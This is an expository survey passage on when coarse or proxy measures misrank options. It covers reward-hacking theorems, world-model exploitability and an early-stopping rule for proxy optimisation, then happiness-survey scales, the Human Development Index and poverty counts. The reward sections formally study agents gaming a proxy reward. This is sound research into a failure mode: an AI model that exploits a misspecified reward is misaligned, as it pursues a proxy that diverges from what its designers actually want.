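Theorem 1 leaves a designer with equivalent rewards, which can still look very different from the true one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) lists the changes that keep the order of all policies. We can multiply the reward by a positive number. We can move reward between the possible results of an action as long as the action's average reward stays the same. The remaining change is *potential shaping*, which gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and replaces the reward for moving from s to s′ with

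R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

When we add up the discounted rewards of a run, the potential added at each step cancels at the next. This leaves only the potential of the starting state, which the policy does not affect.

Suppose a robot is two steps from an exit, gets a reward of 1 for leaving, and discounts by γ = 0.9. If we shape the reward with a potential of 0.9 at the far position, 1 at the near position and 0 at the exit, both steps towards the exit earn 0, while waiting earns −0.09 at the far position and −0.1 at the near one. The new reward penalizes delay instead of rewarding the exit. A robot that waits once at the start gets a discounted total of 0.81 under the original reward and −0.09 under the new one, each 0.09 below the best possible total under that reward.

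*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) uses this freedom to search for an equivalent reward that people find easier to read. A designer may therefore get a simpler formula, but it will make all the same distinctions between policies as the original.

### Finite sets of policies

The results change if the agent has only finitely many policies to choose from, such as the deterministic policies of a finite problem. Skalse and colleagues proved in their Theorem 2 that, in this case, every true reward has another reward that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it and never reverses its ranking of two policies. Their proof gradually turns the true reward into its opposite. Every strict preference must flip along the way, and each must pass through a tie before it flips. If we stop at the first tie, no preference has flipped yet.

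*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. Suppose the robot's only choices are to clean the whole house with probability 0, ½ or 1. Any reward ranks these three policies in order of that probability, in the reverse order, or all equal, so it cannot tie two of them without tying all three. The added condition excludes few sets of policies of practical interest.

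In a post, Skalse is pessimistic about the theorem's usefulness because the reward it guarantees may be almost the same as the true one. If we raise the kitchen's reward from 2 to 2.5, "kitchen" ties with "attic and bedroom" and all other preferences stay the same. This simplifies the reward but saves the owner hardly any trouble. Counting rooms treats far more policies as equal and also works, though we couldn't tell that from the theorem. A designer who wants a much coarser reward has to check it against the available policies.

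The guaranteed reward may also break ties, as rewarding only the attic and the bedroom did when all rooms were worth 1. Theorem 3 tests whether a proper simplification exists. Let D be the number of independent directions in which the available policies' visit counts differ, and let T be the number of independent directions among the differences between policies that truly tie. A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when

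T ≤ D − 2.

A simplification has to keep the true ties, so its slope must be zero in T directions, and D − T directions are left to choose from. One of them only makes the true reward steeper or shallower, or turns it upside down. We need at least one more to tilt the reward until a new pair ties. (The original statement counts D one too high. It would therefore approve a set of just two policies with different values, where the only possible new tie makes the reward trivial.)

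For the robot, D is 3. With rewards of 1, 1.5 and 2, no policies tie, so T is 0 and simplifications exist. If all rooms are worth 1, we can swap the attic for the bedroom, or the bedroom for the kitchen, without changing the true value. T is then 2 and no simplification exists, because any proxy whose value is also unchanged by both swaps must reward all three rooms equally. Such a proxy is trivial, equivalent to the true reward, or its exact reverse.

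The left and right example shows how restrictive the geometry can be. Four policies have 24 possible strict orders, but Skalse and colleagues found by computer that rewards can produce only 12 of them. The table of visit counts explains why. In every column,

3 × stay + switch = 2 × always left + 2 × always right,

so the policies' values obey the same equation under every reward. No reward can rank both "stay" and "switch" above both of the others, for example, since the left side would then be larger than the right.

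The same equation limits which policies can tie. One possible order, from worst to best, is "always left", "stay", "always right", "switch". A reward of 3 for moving from left to right, 2 for moving from right to left, 1 for staying on the right and 0 for staying on the left gives these policies values of 1, 1, 3 and 5, which ties the two worst and keeps the rest of the order. Another reward does the same for the two best. No reward does so for the middle two, because "stay" and "switch" would then have to average to the value of "always left", which is below both. In each of the 12 possible orders, two of the six pairs can be tied, one pair at a time, while keeping the rest of the order. Tying any three policies makes all four tie.

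Whether an infinite set of policies allows simplification depends on which mixtures it contains. Suppose policies A, B and C have true values of 3, 2 and 1, and proxy values of 3, 2 and 2. If the agent can also mix B with C, every mixture has a proxy value of 2, which is below A's, so no ranking is reversed. If it can instead mix A with B and A with C, an even mixture of A and C has a true value of 2 and a proxy value of 2.5. A mixture of 20% A and 80% B has a value of 2.2 on both measures, so the proxy wrongly ranks it below the mixture of A and C.

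### Wrong world models

A ranking of policies can also be wrong when the reward is correct. Many agents plan with a *world model*, a learned predictor of what their actions will lead to, and a policy may do well in the model but badly in reality. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the idea of a hackable pair to this case. A model is *exploitable* if some policy does strictly better than another in the model but strictly worse in the real environment.

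The main result matches Theorem 1. If the set of policies contains a small ball, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or all policies tie in the model or in reality. This again covers near-optimal and near-deterministic policies. The earlier proof does not carry over, because value is linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities. The new proof compares how value in the model and value in reality change with the action probabilities. If some small change raises one value and lowers the other, the model and reality rank the policies before and after the change in opposite orders. If no such change exists anywhere in the ball, the rankings agree for all policies, because value is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, and agreement between such functions in a small region extends to all policies. The argument also works for rewards, so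 it gives Theorem 1 as a special case.

Theorem 2 has no counterpart for finite sets. The counterexample has three policies and two states, and each state has one action that earns 1 and one that earns 0. The first policy always takes the rewarding action, the second takes it in only one state, and the third never takes it. Every world model ranks them in that order, so no model's ranking differs from the true one without reversing it. This failure is harmless, since even a very bad model ranks the policies correctly.

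The paper then asks a more practical question: how far ahead can an agent plan if we tolerate small reversals? Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and for any state and action the model puts at most a share δ of the probability on the wrong next states. The model and reality cannot disagree about a pair of policies by more than ε each, in opposite directions, as long as the horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

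H = ½ × (1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)).

With a tolerance of 1 and a model error of 0.01, this *safe horizon* is ½ × (2 + √400) = 11 steps.

The formula comes from a bound on how far the model can misstate the value of any one policy. For a horizon of h steps, the bound is

h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

With an error of 0.01, the bound is 11 − 11/1.1 = 1 at 11 steps, 3.2 at 20 steps, and almost 50 at 100 steps, about half of the highest possible return. A simple example reaches the bound. An agent earns 1 per step while it remains in a good state. One action keeps it there for certain, and the other has a 1% chance per step of moving it permanently to a state with no reward. Over 11 steps, always taking the safe action is worth 11 and always taking the risky one is worth 10. A model that swaps the two actions has an error of only 0.01, but it ranks the policies in the wrong order and gets each one's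 value wrong by 1.

The planner can still lose more than the tolerance ε, because a model might rank the worse policy slightly ahead when the real difference is larger than ε. If values are misstated by up to 1, the planner is guaranteed to lose no more than 2, for the same reason that the commuter with a class error of d could lose 2d. Typical errors may be smaller than the worst case. In two small examples with a horizon of 10 and very inaccurate models, the largest two-way disagreements were 0.66 and 4.35, while the formula's upper limits were 8.79 and 8.52.

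### Whether training meets the reversals

Skalse and colleagues call their own standard "arguably too strict". A single reversed pair is enough to fail it, and a policy with a low proxy value and a high true value counts as much as the opposite, although a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They do worry about simple policies with low proxy and high true values, since an agent may find one early in training, which would lead people to trust the proxy before the true reward falls. They suggest ignoring reversals below some size, or counting how many pairs a proxy misorders. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* acknowledges the same problem and mentions that measures based on correlation could refine the definition.

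Whether a proxy is hackable also doesn't determine whether the resulting policy is good, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. When the kitchen is worth 3, the room count is hackable even among deterministic policies, yet a robot that maximises it cleans the whole house, which is what the owner wants. When a proxy does lead to bad behaviour, fixing it may not require ranking every policy correctly. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) argue in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* that correcting the reward for a few transitions may be enough to recover the best performance.

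Karwowski and colleagues measured how often optimising a proxy reward lowers the true reward in small environments such as grids, trees and randomly generated problems. They drew a true reward and a second reward at random, blended the two to get proxies at various distances from the true reward, and optimised each proxy with increasing strength. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward ended up lower than it had been at some earlier point. Theorem 1 applies to every proxy in the study that was neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, so the proxy and the true reward ranked some pair of policies in opposite orders far more often than optimisation led to a decline. The percentage depends on how the rewards were drawn, so it may differ for a designer's proxy, which is not a random blend.

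The explanation uses the solid shape of visit counts. Each reward can be drawn as an arrow pointing in the direction that increases it. If the angle between the two arrows is less than 90° and optimisation starts inside the shape, following the proxy's arrow at first also raises the true reward. Eventually the path hits a face of the shape and has to turn to stay within it. After the turn, the proxy may keep rising while the true reward falls.

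This suggests a rule for when to stop. If we know the angle is at most θ, a step is safe as long as the proxy gain, divided by the distance moved in visit counts, is at least sin θ times the length of the proxy's arrow. For the robot with true rewards of 1, 1.5 and 2, the angle to the room count is about 15° and the threshold is about 0.45. Going from cleaning nothing to cleaning the attic gains 1 over a distance of 1, so that step is safe. Going from cleaning the kitchen with probability 0.9 to cleaning the attic for certain gains 0.1 over a distance of about 1.35, or about 0.07 per unit, so the robot should stop before that change.

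In the experiments, stopping by this rule prevented every decline in the true reward. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops training as soon as any reward within the angle could fall, even if the true one would have kept rising. The designer also needs a reliable upper limit on the angle, because the rule may give no protection if the true reward is further from the proxy than that limit.

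## Survey answers on short scales: do averages rank groups correctly?

Researchers often compare the happiness of two groups by asking people to choose one of a few ordered answers. They number the answers and treat the group with the higher average as happier. The answers are a coarse measure, because people who are not equally happy can give the same one. The share of a group at each level of happiness is like the probability of each outcome of an uncertain plan, so average answers can misrank groups for the same reasons that pass rates can misrank plans. The gaps between the numbers may not match the differences in happiness between the answers, and people who give the same answer may be happier in one group than in the other.

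### Which comparisons an ordinal scale supports

Measurement theorists call a statement *meaningful* if it stays true under every relabelling that the scale allows. An ordinal scale allows any relabelling that keeps the order, and comparisons of averages often fail this test.

Suppose we ask 100 people in each of two groups how happy they are. In group A, 20 say they are not too happy, 50 pretty happy and 30 very happy. In group B, the numbers are 10, 75 and 15.

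| Labels for the three answers | Average in group A | Average in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2.10 | 2.05 |
| 1, 2, 5 | 2.70 | 2.35 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 2.90 | 2.95 |

All three sets of labels preserve the order of the answers, but the third gives group B the higher average. The claim that group A has the higher average is therefore not meaningful on this scale. We can still meaningfully say that group A has more very happy people, and compare the median answers, which are the same here.

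To see when the order changes, we can write the difference between the averages, A minus B, as

0.15 × (step from "pretty" to "very") − 0.10 × (step from "not too" to "pretty").

Group A has 15 percentage points more people at the top answer than group B, but 10 points fewer above the bottom answer. Group A has the higher average as long as the step in score from the bottom answer to the middle one is less than 1.5 times the step from the middle to the top. If both differences had favoured group A, it would have had the higher average under any scores that rise from the bottom answer to the top.

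The Happier Lives Institute applies the same reasoning to the 2021 World Happiness Report, which ranked Finland first with an average life satisfaction of 7.889 out of 10. If the answers are only ordinal, that average has no meaning.

### Differences too small to notice

Sorting outcomes into classes is also difficult when people can't notice small differences. In 1956 the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce gave the example of a coffee drinker who prefers one cube of sugar to five. The drinker is given 401 cups, the first with one cube and each of the others with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. The drinker can't tell neighbouring cups apart and so ranks them equally, but prefers the first cup to the last.

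Luce called this kind of ranking a *semiorder*. In its simplest form, one outcome ranks above another only if its value is higher by more than a fixed threshold. Two outcomes can therefore each tie with a third without tying with each other. But if two cups are each in the same class as a third, all three are in one class. Since the drinker can't tell any cup from the next, a coarse measure that keeps every tie must put all 401 cups in one class. A measure with two or more classes separates some pair of cups that the drinker can't tell apart.

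Survey answers have the same problem. Two people whose happiness differs too little to notice may still give different answers, because one is just above the cutoff between two answers and the other is just below it. If many people are just below a cutoff, a change that none of them notices could raise the average answer. The effect is small if few people are near a cutoff.

### What three answers reveal about average happiness

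Relabelling the answers treats everyone who gives the same answer as equally happy. In *The sad truth about happiness scales*, the economists Bond and Lang (2019) drop this assumption and ask when survey answers show which of two groups is happier on average. They treat happiness as a continuous quantity that each person compares with internal cutoffs to choose an answer, and they assume at first that everyone has the same cutoffs.

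Bond and Lang (2018) set out the condition for three answers in the article's empirical appendix. We can be sure that one group is happier than another, whatever the distribution of happiness, only if

- nobody in the happier group gives the lowest answer,
- nobody in the other group gives the highest answer, and
- the share of the happier group that is "very happy" is at least as large as the share of the other group that is "pretty happy".

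The first two requirements are needed because the lowest and highest answers cover unlimited ranges of happiness. If we stretch the bottom of the scale far enough, a few very unhappy people can outweigh everyone else. The third requirement covers the worst case within the middle answer, where the happier group's "pretty happy" members are all near the bottom of that range and the other group's are all near the top.

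Suppose 60% of one group is very happy and 40% pretty happy, while 55% of another is pretty happy and 45% not too happy. The first group must then be happier. If the second group were instead 65% pretty happy and 35% not too happy, we could no longer be sure.

Real groups almost never differ this much. Bond and Lang checked the data behind nine well-known findings, using the corresponding condition for longer scales, and none met it. The closest case was Malaysia in the World Values Survey, where none of the 1,300 respondents chose "not at all happy". In every other country, at least some respondents chose each answer, so even Malaysia could not be ranked against any of them.

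### How rescaling reverses the order

Researchers usually get around this by assuming a shape for the distribution. *Ordered probit*, a standard method, assumes that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. The zero point and unit are arbitrary, so we can set the two cutoffs at 0 and 1. The shares giving each answer then determine the curve's mean and standard deviation. In an earlier draft of the article, Bond and Lang (2016) give an example with two groups, which we can call C and D.

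| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Not too happy | 20% | 19% |
| Pretty happy | 60% | 53% |
| Very happy | 20% | 28% |
| Mean of the bell curve | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Standard deviation | 0.59 | 0.68 |

Group D has fewer people at the bottom answer and more at the top, so no relabelling of the answers can give group C the higher average. But D's bell curve is wider, and the two curves cross at the 13th percentile. The unhappiest 13% of D are less happy than the unhappiest 13% of C, so neither group dominates the other.

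Since happiness is ordinal, we can replace each level h with any increasing function of h. If happiness has mean m and standard deviation s, replacing h with exp(ch), where c is positive, gives a *log-normal* distribution with a long upper tail and the average

exp(cm + ½c²s²).

Replacing h with −exp(−ch) gives a long lower tail and the average

−exp(−cm + ½c²s²).

In both formulas, the term with the mean grows in proportion to c and the term with the standard deviation grows with c². For large enough c, the width of the curve therefore decides the ranking. A long upper tail favours the wider group and a long lower tail favours the narrower one. The two groups' averages are equal when

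c = 2(m₁ − m₂) / (s₂² − s₁²),

where a negative answer means that the lower tail has to be stretched. For groups D and C, this gives 0.20/(0.59² − 0.68²), or about −1.75. Beyond that point, group C has the higher average.

Such a log-normal reversal exists whenever the means and variances both differ. If the variances are exactly equal, the curves differ only in position, so one group dominates the other. Bond and Lang argue that we can never establish from a sample that the variances are exactly equal, so some rescaling could always reverse the result.

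It is harder to say whether such a rescaling is believable. Bond and Lang compare the resulting distributions with US incomes, whose mean is at the 74th percentile, and US wealth, whose mean is at the 80th. By this measure, a log-normal distribution is as skewed as incomes when c × s is 1.29 and as skewed as wealth when it is 1.68. With c at −1.75, c × s is about −1.03 for group C and −1.19 for group D, so a reversal requires less skew than incomes have, though in the opposite direction.

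### Nine findings re-analysed

Bond and Lang applied this method to findings about income, age, unemployment, country, neighbourhood, family life, sex and disability. The table lists the results for which they give a single reversal point.

| Result with bell curves | c at reversal | Skew required |
|---|---|---|
| US happiness falls slightly as national income rises | −0.68 | Less than US incomes |
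| Unemployment hurts more than inflation | 0.375 | Less than US incomes |
| Moving to a low-poverty area raises happiness | 1.33 | Less than US incomes |
| Married men are happier than single men | 0.32 | Less than US incomes |
| Men with children at home are less happy | −0.74 | Similar to US wealth |
| Women with children at home are less happy | −0.64 | Similar to US wealth |
| Disabled people are less happy | 1.41 | Much more than US wealth |
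| Married women are happier than single women | −2.69 | Much more than US wealth |
| US women's happiness has fallen relative to men's | −4.7 | Much more than US wealth |

The first row concerns the *Easterlin paradox*. Richer people in a country tend to be happier than poorer ones, yet average happiness does not seem to rise as the country grows richer. Using US surveys from 1973 to 2006, Bond and Lang found that the mean and the spread of happiness both fell as income per person rose. Stretching the lower tail gives more weight to the shrinking group of very unhappy people. At c = −0.68 the relation between income and average happiness is roughly zero, and at more negative values it is positive.

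The positive relation is *statistically significant* at the 5% level only at c = −2.25, where chance alone would rarely produce a relation so strong. That is slightly more skew than in US incomes, for which c = 2.10 in these data. A moderate rescaling removes the paradox's negative sign, but a strong one is needed to show that growth makes Americans happier.

The effects on national rankings were larger. Nigeria ranked first of the countries surveyed when Bond and Lang stretched the upper tail to match the skew of US wealth, and last when they stretched the lower tail by the same amount. Uzbekistan stayed between second and eighth. In some countries, whether happiness followed the commonly claimed U-shape over life also depended on the scale. Denmark's age pattern was roughly U-shaped under the bell-curve assumption, but happiness rose steadily with age when they stretched the upper tail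 and fell steadily when they stretched the lower one. Rescaling changed the age pattern little in Spain, France, Ireland and Portugal, but the pattern differed among these countries, and in Portugal happiness declined with age.

 

### Whether groups use the scale alike

All of these comparisons assume that everyone has the same cutoffs. A scale with three possible answers can't test this, because the shares giving each answer are just enough to fit the mean and standard deviation. With four or more possible answers, we can fix the first two cutoffs at 0 and 1 and check whether the others match across groups. Bond and Lang rejected equal cutoffs in every case they could test, including comparisons by age, country, marital status and disability.

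In Britain, for example, disabled people chose the top answer on a seven-point scale once their satisfaction reached an estimated level of 6.74, while other people chose it only from 7.73. Some of the apparent adaptation to disability may therefore be a lower standard for calling oneself satisfied. But the test also assumes normal or log-normal distributions, so a rejection could mean that the assumed shape is wrong.

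In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues tested this more directly by giving about 3,350 online workers questions designed to have the same objective answer for everyone. People used the scales in substantially different ways, and these differences were correlated with demographic characteristics. A comparison between demographic groups can therefore be wrong even if every individual spaces the answers evenly.

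### Possible reversals and likely ones

Bond and Lang ask whether any scale consistent with the answers would reverse a finding. Their critics can agree with them on the mathematics and still disagree about how far to trust an average, because the critics ask how likely it is that people use a scale that reverses the finding.

*How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (Kaiser and Vendrik, 2020) re-examines the Easterlin paradox by changing only the numbers assigned to the answers. As US income rose, the share of "very happy" people fell about 2.11 times as fast as the share of "not too happy" people. Average happiness therefore rises with income only if the step from "not too" to "pretty" is more than 2.11 times the step from "pretty" to "very". Even if the upper step is zero, the rise is not statistically significant.

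Bond and Lang did find a significant rise, mainly because their method also lets happiness vary among people who give the same answer. The survey doesn't record this variation, so Kaiser and Vendrik consider reversals that depend on it speculative. For the same reason, nobody can rule those reversals out.

In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) measured how unevenly people space the answers. Their index C is the standard deviation of the steps between neighbouring answers, divided by its largest possible value. C is 0 if all steps are equal and 1 if a single step covers the whole scale.

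In April 2026, 1,127 people in the UK and US rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then positioned a slider for each answer to show how far apart the answers had seemed. The sliders started in random positions so that the layout would not suggest equal steps. Among people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average C was 0.174 after corrections for low effort and for people who said they meant the steps to be equal. About 36% wanted exactly equal steps, roughly a third more had a C below 0.2, and few had a C above 0.5.

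People may not know how they use a scale, so Kaiser and Lepinteur compared this result with results from other methods. In one, people rated their height from 0 to 10 and then reported it in ordinary units. This gave a C of about 0.14, and the same exercise with weight gave 0.17 in one survey and 0.24 in another. These checks don't require people to know how they space their answers, but they assume that people rate happiness much as they rate their height and weight.

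Kaiser and Lepinteur also derived the smallest C that would reverse a comparison. As long as the relabelling keeps every step positive, it is

(difference in averages) / (range of labels × √(K − 2) × S),

where K is the number of answers. To find S, we take the difference between the groups in the share of people above each cutoff, and calculate the standard deviation of these differences. For groups A and B, the differences are −0.10 and 0.15, so S is 0.125 and the smallest C is 0.05/(2 × 1 × 0.125) = 0.2. This matches the earlier result that the order changes when one step is 1.5 times the other. The step ratio of 2.11 in the Easterlin paradox corresponds to a C of about 0.36.

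They then replicated more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers. Of these, 28,522 estimates from 73 papers concern wellbeing. For about 60% of the wellbeing estimates, some relabelling could reverse the sign, but this falls to about 25% if C is at most 0.2. Most of the wellbeing estimates are for control variables, and the original papers didn't print them. Among the estimates that the papers based their conclusions on, almost none of those significant at the 5% level changed sign when C was at most 0.2.

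Statistical significance was less robust. About 85% of the main estimates with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 could lose significance with a C between 0.15 and 0.2. Of those with p-values below 0.001, 95% stayed significant at the 5% level under any relabelling. The other 16 papers, on subjects such as trust and attitudes to risk, had rates of possible sign reversal similar to or somewhat higher than those of wellbeing papers in the same journals.

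This is good evidence that a clear difference on a long scale usually has the right sign, but weaker evidence about the surveys that Bond and Lang criticised. Only 0.01% of the wellbeing estimates came from three-point scales, and the benchmark of 0.2 comes from an 11-point scale. Kaiser and Vendrik note that people seem to space answers less evenly when there are only three options. Long scales also leave less room for differences among people who give the same answer. When Kaiser and Lepinteur measured life satisfaction both in discrete steps and continuously, the two measures gave nearly identical results.

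### Why relative sizes are less reliable

Changing the spacing between answers can change the size of an effect without changing its sign. Kaiser and Lepinteur compared the effects of unemployment and income in nine studies. On average, the harm from unemployment was 2 to 5 times the benefit of a one-unit rise in the logarithm of household income, depending on which plausible spacing they used. Without a limit on C, the range was 1 to 10.

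This matters when a government chooses between policies that affect different things. Suppose one policy keeps one more person in every hundred in work, and another raises everyone's log income by 0.03, or about 3%. If unemployment counts as much as 2 units of log income, the jobs policy is worth 0.02 and the income policy ranks first. At 5 units, the jobs policy is worth 0.05 and ranks first. The ranking reverses even though both effects keep their signs.

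Large samples don't remove the problem. From 1.2 million US survey responses, Kaiser and Lepinteur estimated that a person on the median income would need about $226,000 more a year to make up for being unemployed. Allowing a C of 0.2 widened this to between $186,000 and $312,000. Bond and Lang also found that, with bell curves, a percentage point of unemployment did as much harm as 1.73 points of inflation, but modestly stretching the upper tail made a point of each equally harmful.

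### Response times

*Happy Times* (Liu and Netzer, 2023) proposes using response times to detect differences in happiness among people who give the same answer. Someone far above the cutoff between "unhappy" and "happy" should find the question easy and answer quickly, while someone close to the cutoff should take longer. If the same distance from the cutoff produces the same response time in both groups, researchers can infer from the times how happiness is distributed on each side of it.

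With two possible answers, one group's happiness dominates another's if, at every time limit, the share of people who have answered "happy" is at least as large in the first group as in the second, and the share who have answered "unhappy" is no larger. This is much easier to satisfy than the condition without response times, which requires everyone in one group to answer "happy" and everyone in the other to answer "unhappy". Liu and Netzer show that the method still works with some kinds of random variation in speed. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) extends the theory to other properties that response times can reveal.

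To test the idea, Liu and Netzer surveyed about 8,000 people online and followed each question with a more detailed one. People who went on to choose "very happy" over "moderately happy", for example, had on average answered the first question faster. The same pattern held in all 28 comparisons and was significant at the 1% level in 25. But in their regressions, these differences in detailed answers explained less than 1% of the variation in response times, so the method needs large groups and is of little use for judging any one person.

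Response times confirmed the ranking of averages in every pair of groups compared for questions about risk and about satisfaction with work and social life. They confirmed it in only some pairs for questions about overall happiness, trust and political attitudes, and often did not confirm it for questions about patience.

The method failed completely when questions had three possible answers. Someone in the middle category who moves away from one cutoff moves towards the other, so a slow answer could come from someone near either cutoff. Liu and Netzer therefore suggest that surveys that record response times may do better with two answers than with three.

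## Re-analyses of indices and pass marks in public use

Governments and international agencies rank countries, schools and hospitals with coarse measures, and sometimes attach money or sanctions to the results. Some of these measures add up components with fixed weights, and others count the people on one side of a threshold. Researchers have re-analysed the detailed data behind both kinds to see how easily the rankings change. For pass rates and waiting times, they have also studied how schools and hospitals behaved once the measure had consequences for them.

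### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme has published the Human Development Index (HDI) since 1990. The index combines scores for health (based on life expectancy), education and income per person. From 1994 to 2009 it was the plain average of the three scores, and since 2010 it has been their geometric mean, the cube root of their product (Seth and McGillivray, 2018, *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*). Both versions weight the three scores equally.

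Nobody has a strong argument for exactly equal weights. One early critic thought income deserved more weight because it lets people choose among many other goods, but conceded that any set of weights is hard to justify. The fine measure here would be an index with the right weights, which nobody knows. We can still check whether a ranking holds under every reasonable weighting.

Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, call a comparison between two countries *robust* if no weighting in an allowed set reverses it. We can test this by checking only the extreme weightings, although the set contains infinitely many. One country's lead over another is the weighted average of its leads on the separate components, so if we mix two weightings, the new lead lies between the two old ones. Every weighting in the set is a mixture of the extreme ones, so a country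 that is never behind under those is never behind under any of the others.

If we allow every possible weighting, including those that put all the weight on a single component, a comparison is *fully robust* exactly when the leading country does at least as well as the other on every component. This condition is much like dominance between plans.

A revised version of the paper, Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), gives the scores for two pairs of countries in 2004.

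| Country | Health | Education | Income | HDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.925 | 0.993 | 0.954 | 0.957 |
| Sweden | 0.922 | 0.982 | 0.949 | 0.951 |
| Ireland | 0.882 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.956 |
| Canada | 0.919 | 0.970 | 0.959 | 0.950 |

Australia leads Sweden by 0.006, and Ireland leads Canada by the same amount. Australia is ahead on all three components, so no weighting can put Sweden first. Ireland is ahead by 0.020 on education and 0.036 on income but behind by 0.037 on health.

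Suppose we allow any weighting that gives each component at least a quarter of the weight. The extreme weightings then give a half to one component and a quarter to each of the others. With a half on health, Ireland's lead is

½ × (−0.037) + ¼ × 0.020 + ¼ × 0.036 = −0.0045,

so Canada ranks first and the comparison is not robust. If education and income share the remaining weight equally, Canada overtakes Ireland once health gets more than about 43%.

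Foster and colleagues also measure how robust a comparison is, by calculating

(lead on the index) ÷ (lead on the index + largest deficit on any component).

For Ireland and Canada, the robustness is 0.006/(0.006 + 0.037), or about 14%, so we can move 14% of the way from equal weights towards any single component before the ranking changes. Iceland's lead over the United States was twice as large, at 0.012, and its robustness was 28%. Australia's lead over Sweden was smaller than Iceland's but had a robustness of 100%, so the size of a lead on the index is a poor guide to whether it would hold if the weights changed.

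The same test works for the geometric mean if we first take the logarithm of each score. Full robustness doesn't depend on how the components are scaled, because a country that is ahead on life expectancy stays ahead under any rescaling that keeps the order.

### Why correlated components help

Foster and colleagues applied the test to every pair of countries in the HDI and in two other indices. The Index of Economic Freedom, from the Wall Street Journal and the Heritage Foundation, averages ten scores in areas such as trade and property rights. The Environmental Performance Index, which Yale and Columbia universities developed with other bodies, combines many indicators that can be grouped into two, six or ten components.

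| Index | Components | Fully robust comparisons | Upper limit from the least correlated pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Development, 1998 | 3 | 73.2% | 80% |
| Human Development, 2004 | 3 | 69.8% | 78% |
| Environmental Performance, 2008 | 2 | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| Economic Freedom, 2008 | 10 | 6.5% | 33% |
| Environmental Performance, 2008 | 6 | 4.2% | 43% |
| Environmental Performance, 2008 | 10 | 1.5% | 38% |

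The upper limits come from *Kendall's tau*, a measure of correlation. For two components, tau is the share of country pairs that they rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. If an index has only these two components, a comparison is fully robust exactly when they agree, so the share of fully robust comparisons is (1 + tau)/2, or a half if the components are unrelated. With more components, a comparison is fully robust only if one country is ahead on all of them, so the pair of components with the lowest tau sets an upper limit on the share. The true share can be far lower, as it is for the indices with six or ten components.

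In the 2004 Human Development Index (HDI), the lowest rank correlation (tau) between two components was 0.55, for health and education. Countries where people live longer tend to have more schooling and higher incomes, so most pairs of countries rank the same way whichever component is emphasised. If each component must have at least a quarter of the weight, 91.8% of comparisons are robust, meaning that the ranking is the same for every allowed set of weights.

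Having fewer components doesn't make an index more trustworthy. The three versions of the Environmental Performance Index use the same data and rank countries identically at their official weights. The version with two components looks more robust because it holds the weights inside each component fixed. Splitting the components lets those weights vary and reveals disagreements that the averages had hidden. The number of components doesn't matter in itself, since replacing a component with two exact copies that share its weight changes nothing.

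High robustness can also mean that the components are redundant, since any one of them would give the whole ranking if they all always ranked countries in the same order. And the test cannot detect an important component that the index leaves out. Australia ranks above Sweden under any weighting of health, education and income, but adding a fourth component on which Sweden was ahead could reverse that order.

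The overall percentages are also a poor guide to comparisons between countries with similar scores. Among the ten highest-ranked countries in 2004, only four of 45 comparisons were fully robust, and 20 had a robustness of at least 25%. The HDI therefore ranks countries with very different scores much more reliably than countries with similar scores, although newspapers tend to report exact ranks.

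### Improvements over time

Governments also use the HDI to judge their own progress. The abstract of *Composite Indices, Alternative Weights, and Comparison Robustness* (Seth and McGillivray, 2016) reports that more than two-thirds of countries' improvements between 1980 and 2013 were not robust. The detailed results in the 2018 version are much more reassuring about the index.

Seth and McGillivray allowed the weights on health and education to vary between 0.1 and 0.7, and the weight on income between 0.05 and 0.9. They excluded weightings that ignore a component, because these defeat the purpose of an index with several components. Since the weights must add up to one, the weight on income can be at most 0.8, which leaves only five extreme weightings to check.

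Over the whole period from 1980 to 2013, the HDI rose in all 123 countries studied. These improvements were robust in 110 countries with the plain average and in 111 with the geometric mean. The two-thirds figure matches a much stricter test, which requires a country to improve robustly in each of six shorter periods. Only 33 countries passed with the plain average and 36 with the geometric mean, so more than 70% failed in both cases.

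A country can fail this stricter test because of one bad period. Across the six periods, there were 678 improvements under the plain average, of which 569 (84%) were robust. Most of the improvements that were not robust came in the early periods. Between 1980 and 1985, income fell in 54 countries, and only 78 of the 111 improvements in the index were robust. In those years, a country's apparent progress often depended on how heavily its gains in health and schooling were weighted against its loss of income. Such conflicts were less common after 2000.

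### Counting the poor

The most familiar measure of poverty works like a pass mark, counting the people whose incomes are below a poverty line. *Poverty* (Sen, 1976) proposed a replacement because this count ignores how far below the line their incomes fall. At the time, the debate about whether rural poverty in India had increased relied almost entirely on the count.

Sen set out two requirements for a measure of poverty. Measured poverty should rise when a poor person loses income and nothing else changes, and when a poor person gives income to someone richer. The count of people below the poverty line fails both. For example, it stays the same when a family already below the line loses half its income.

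The handbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* distinguishes requirements that poverty must fall from weaker ones that it must not rise. When a poor person gains and nobody loses, the count of poor people either falls or stays the same, so it never contradicts a finer measure that counts the gain as an improvement. Transfers cause a more serious failure, because the count falls when a very poor person becomes even poorer by giving someone else enough money to rise above the poverty line.

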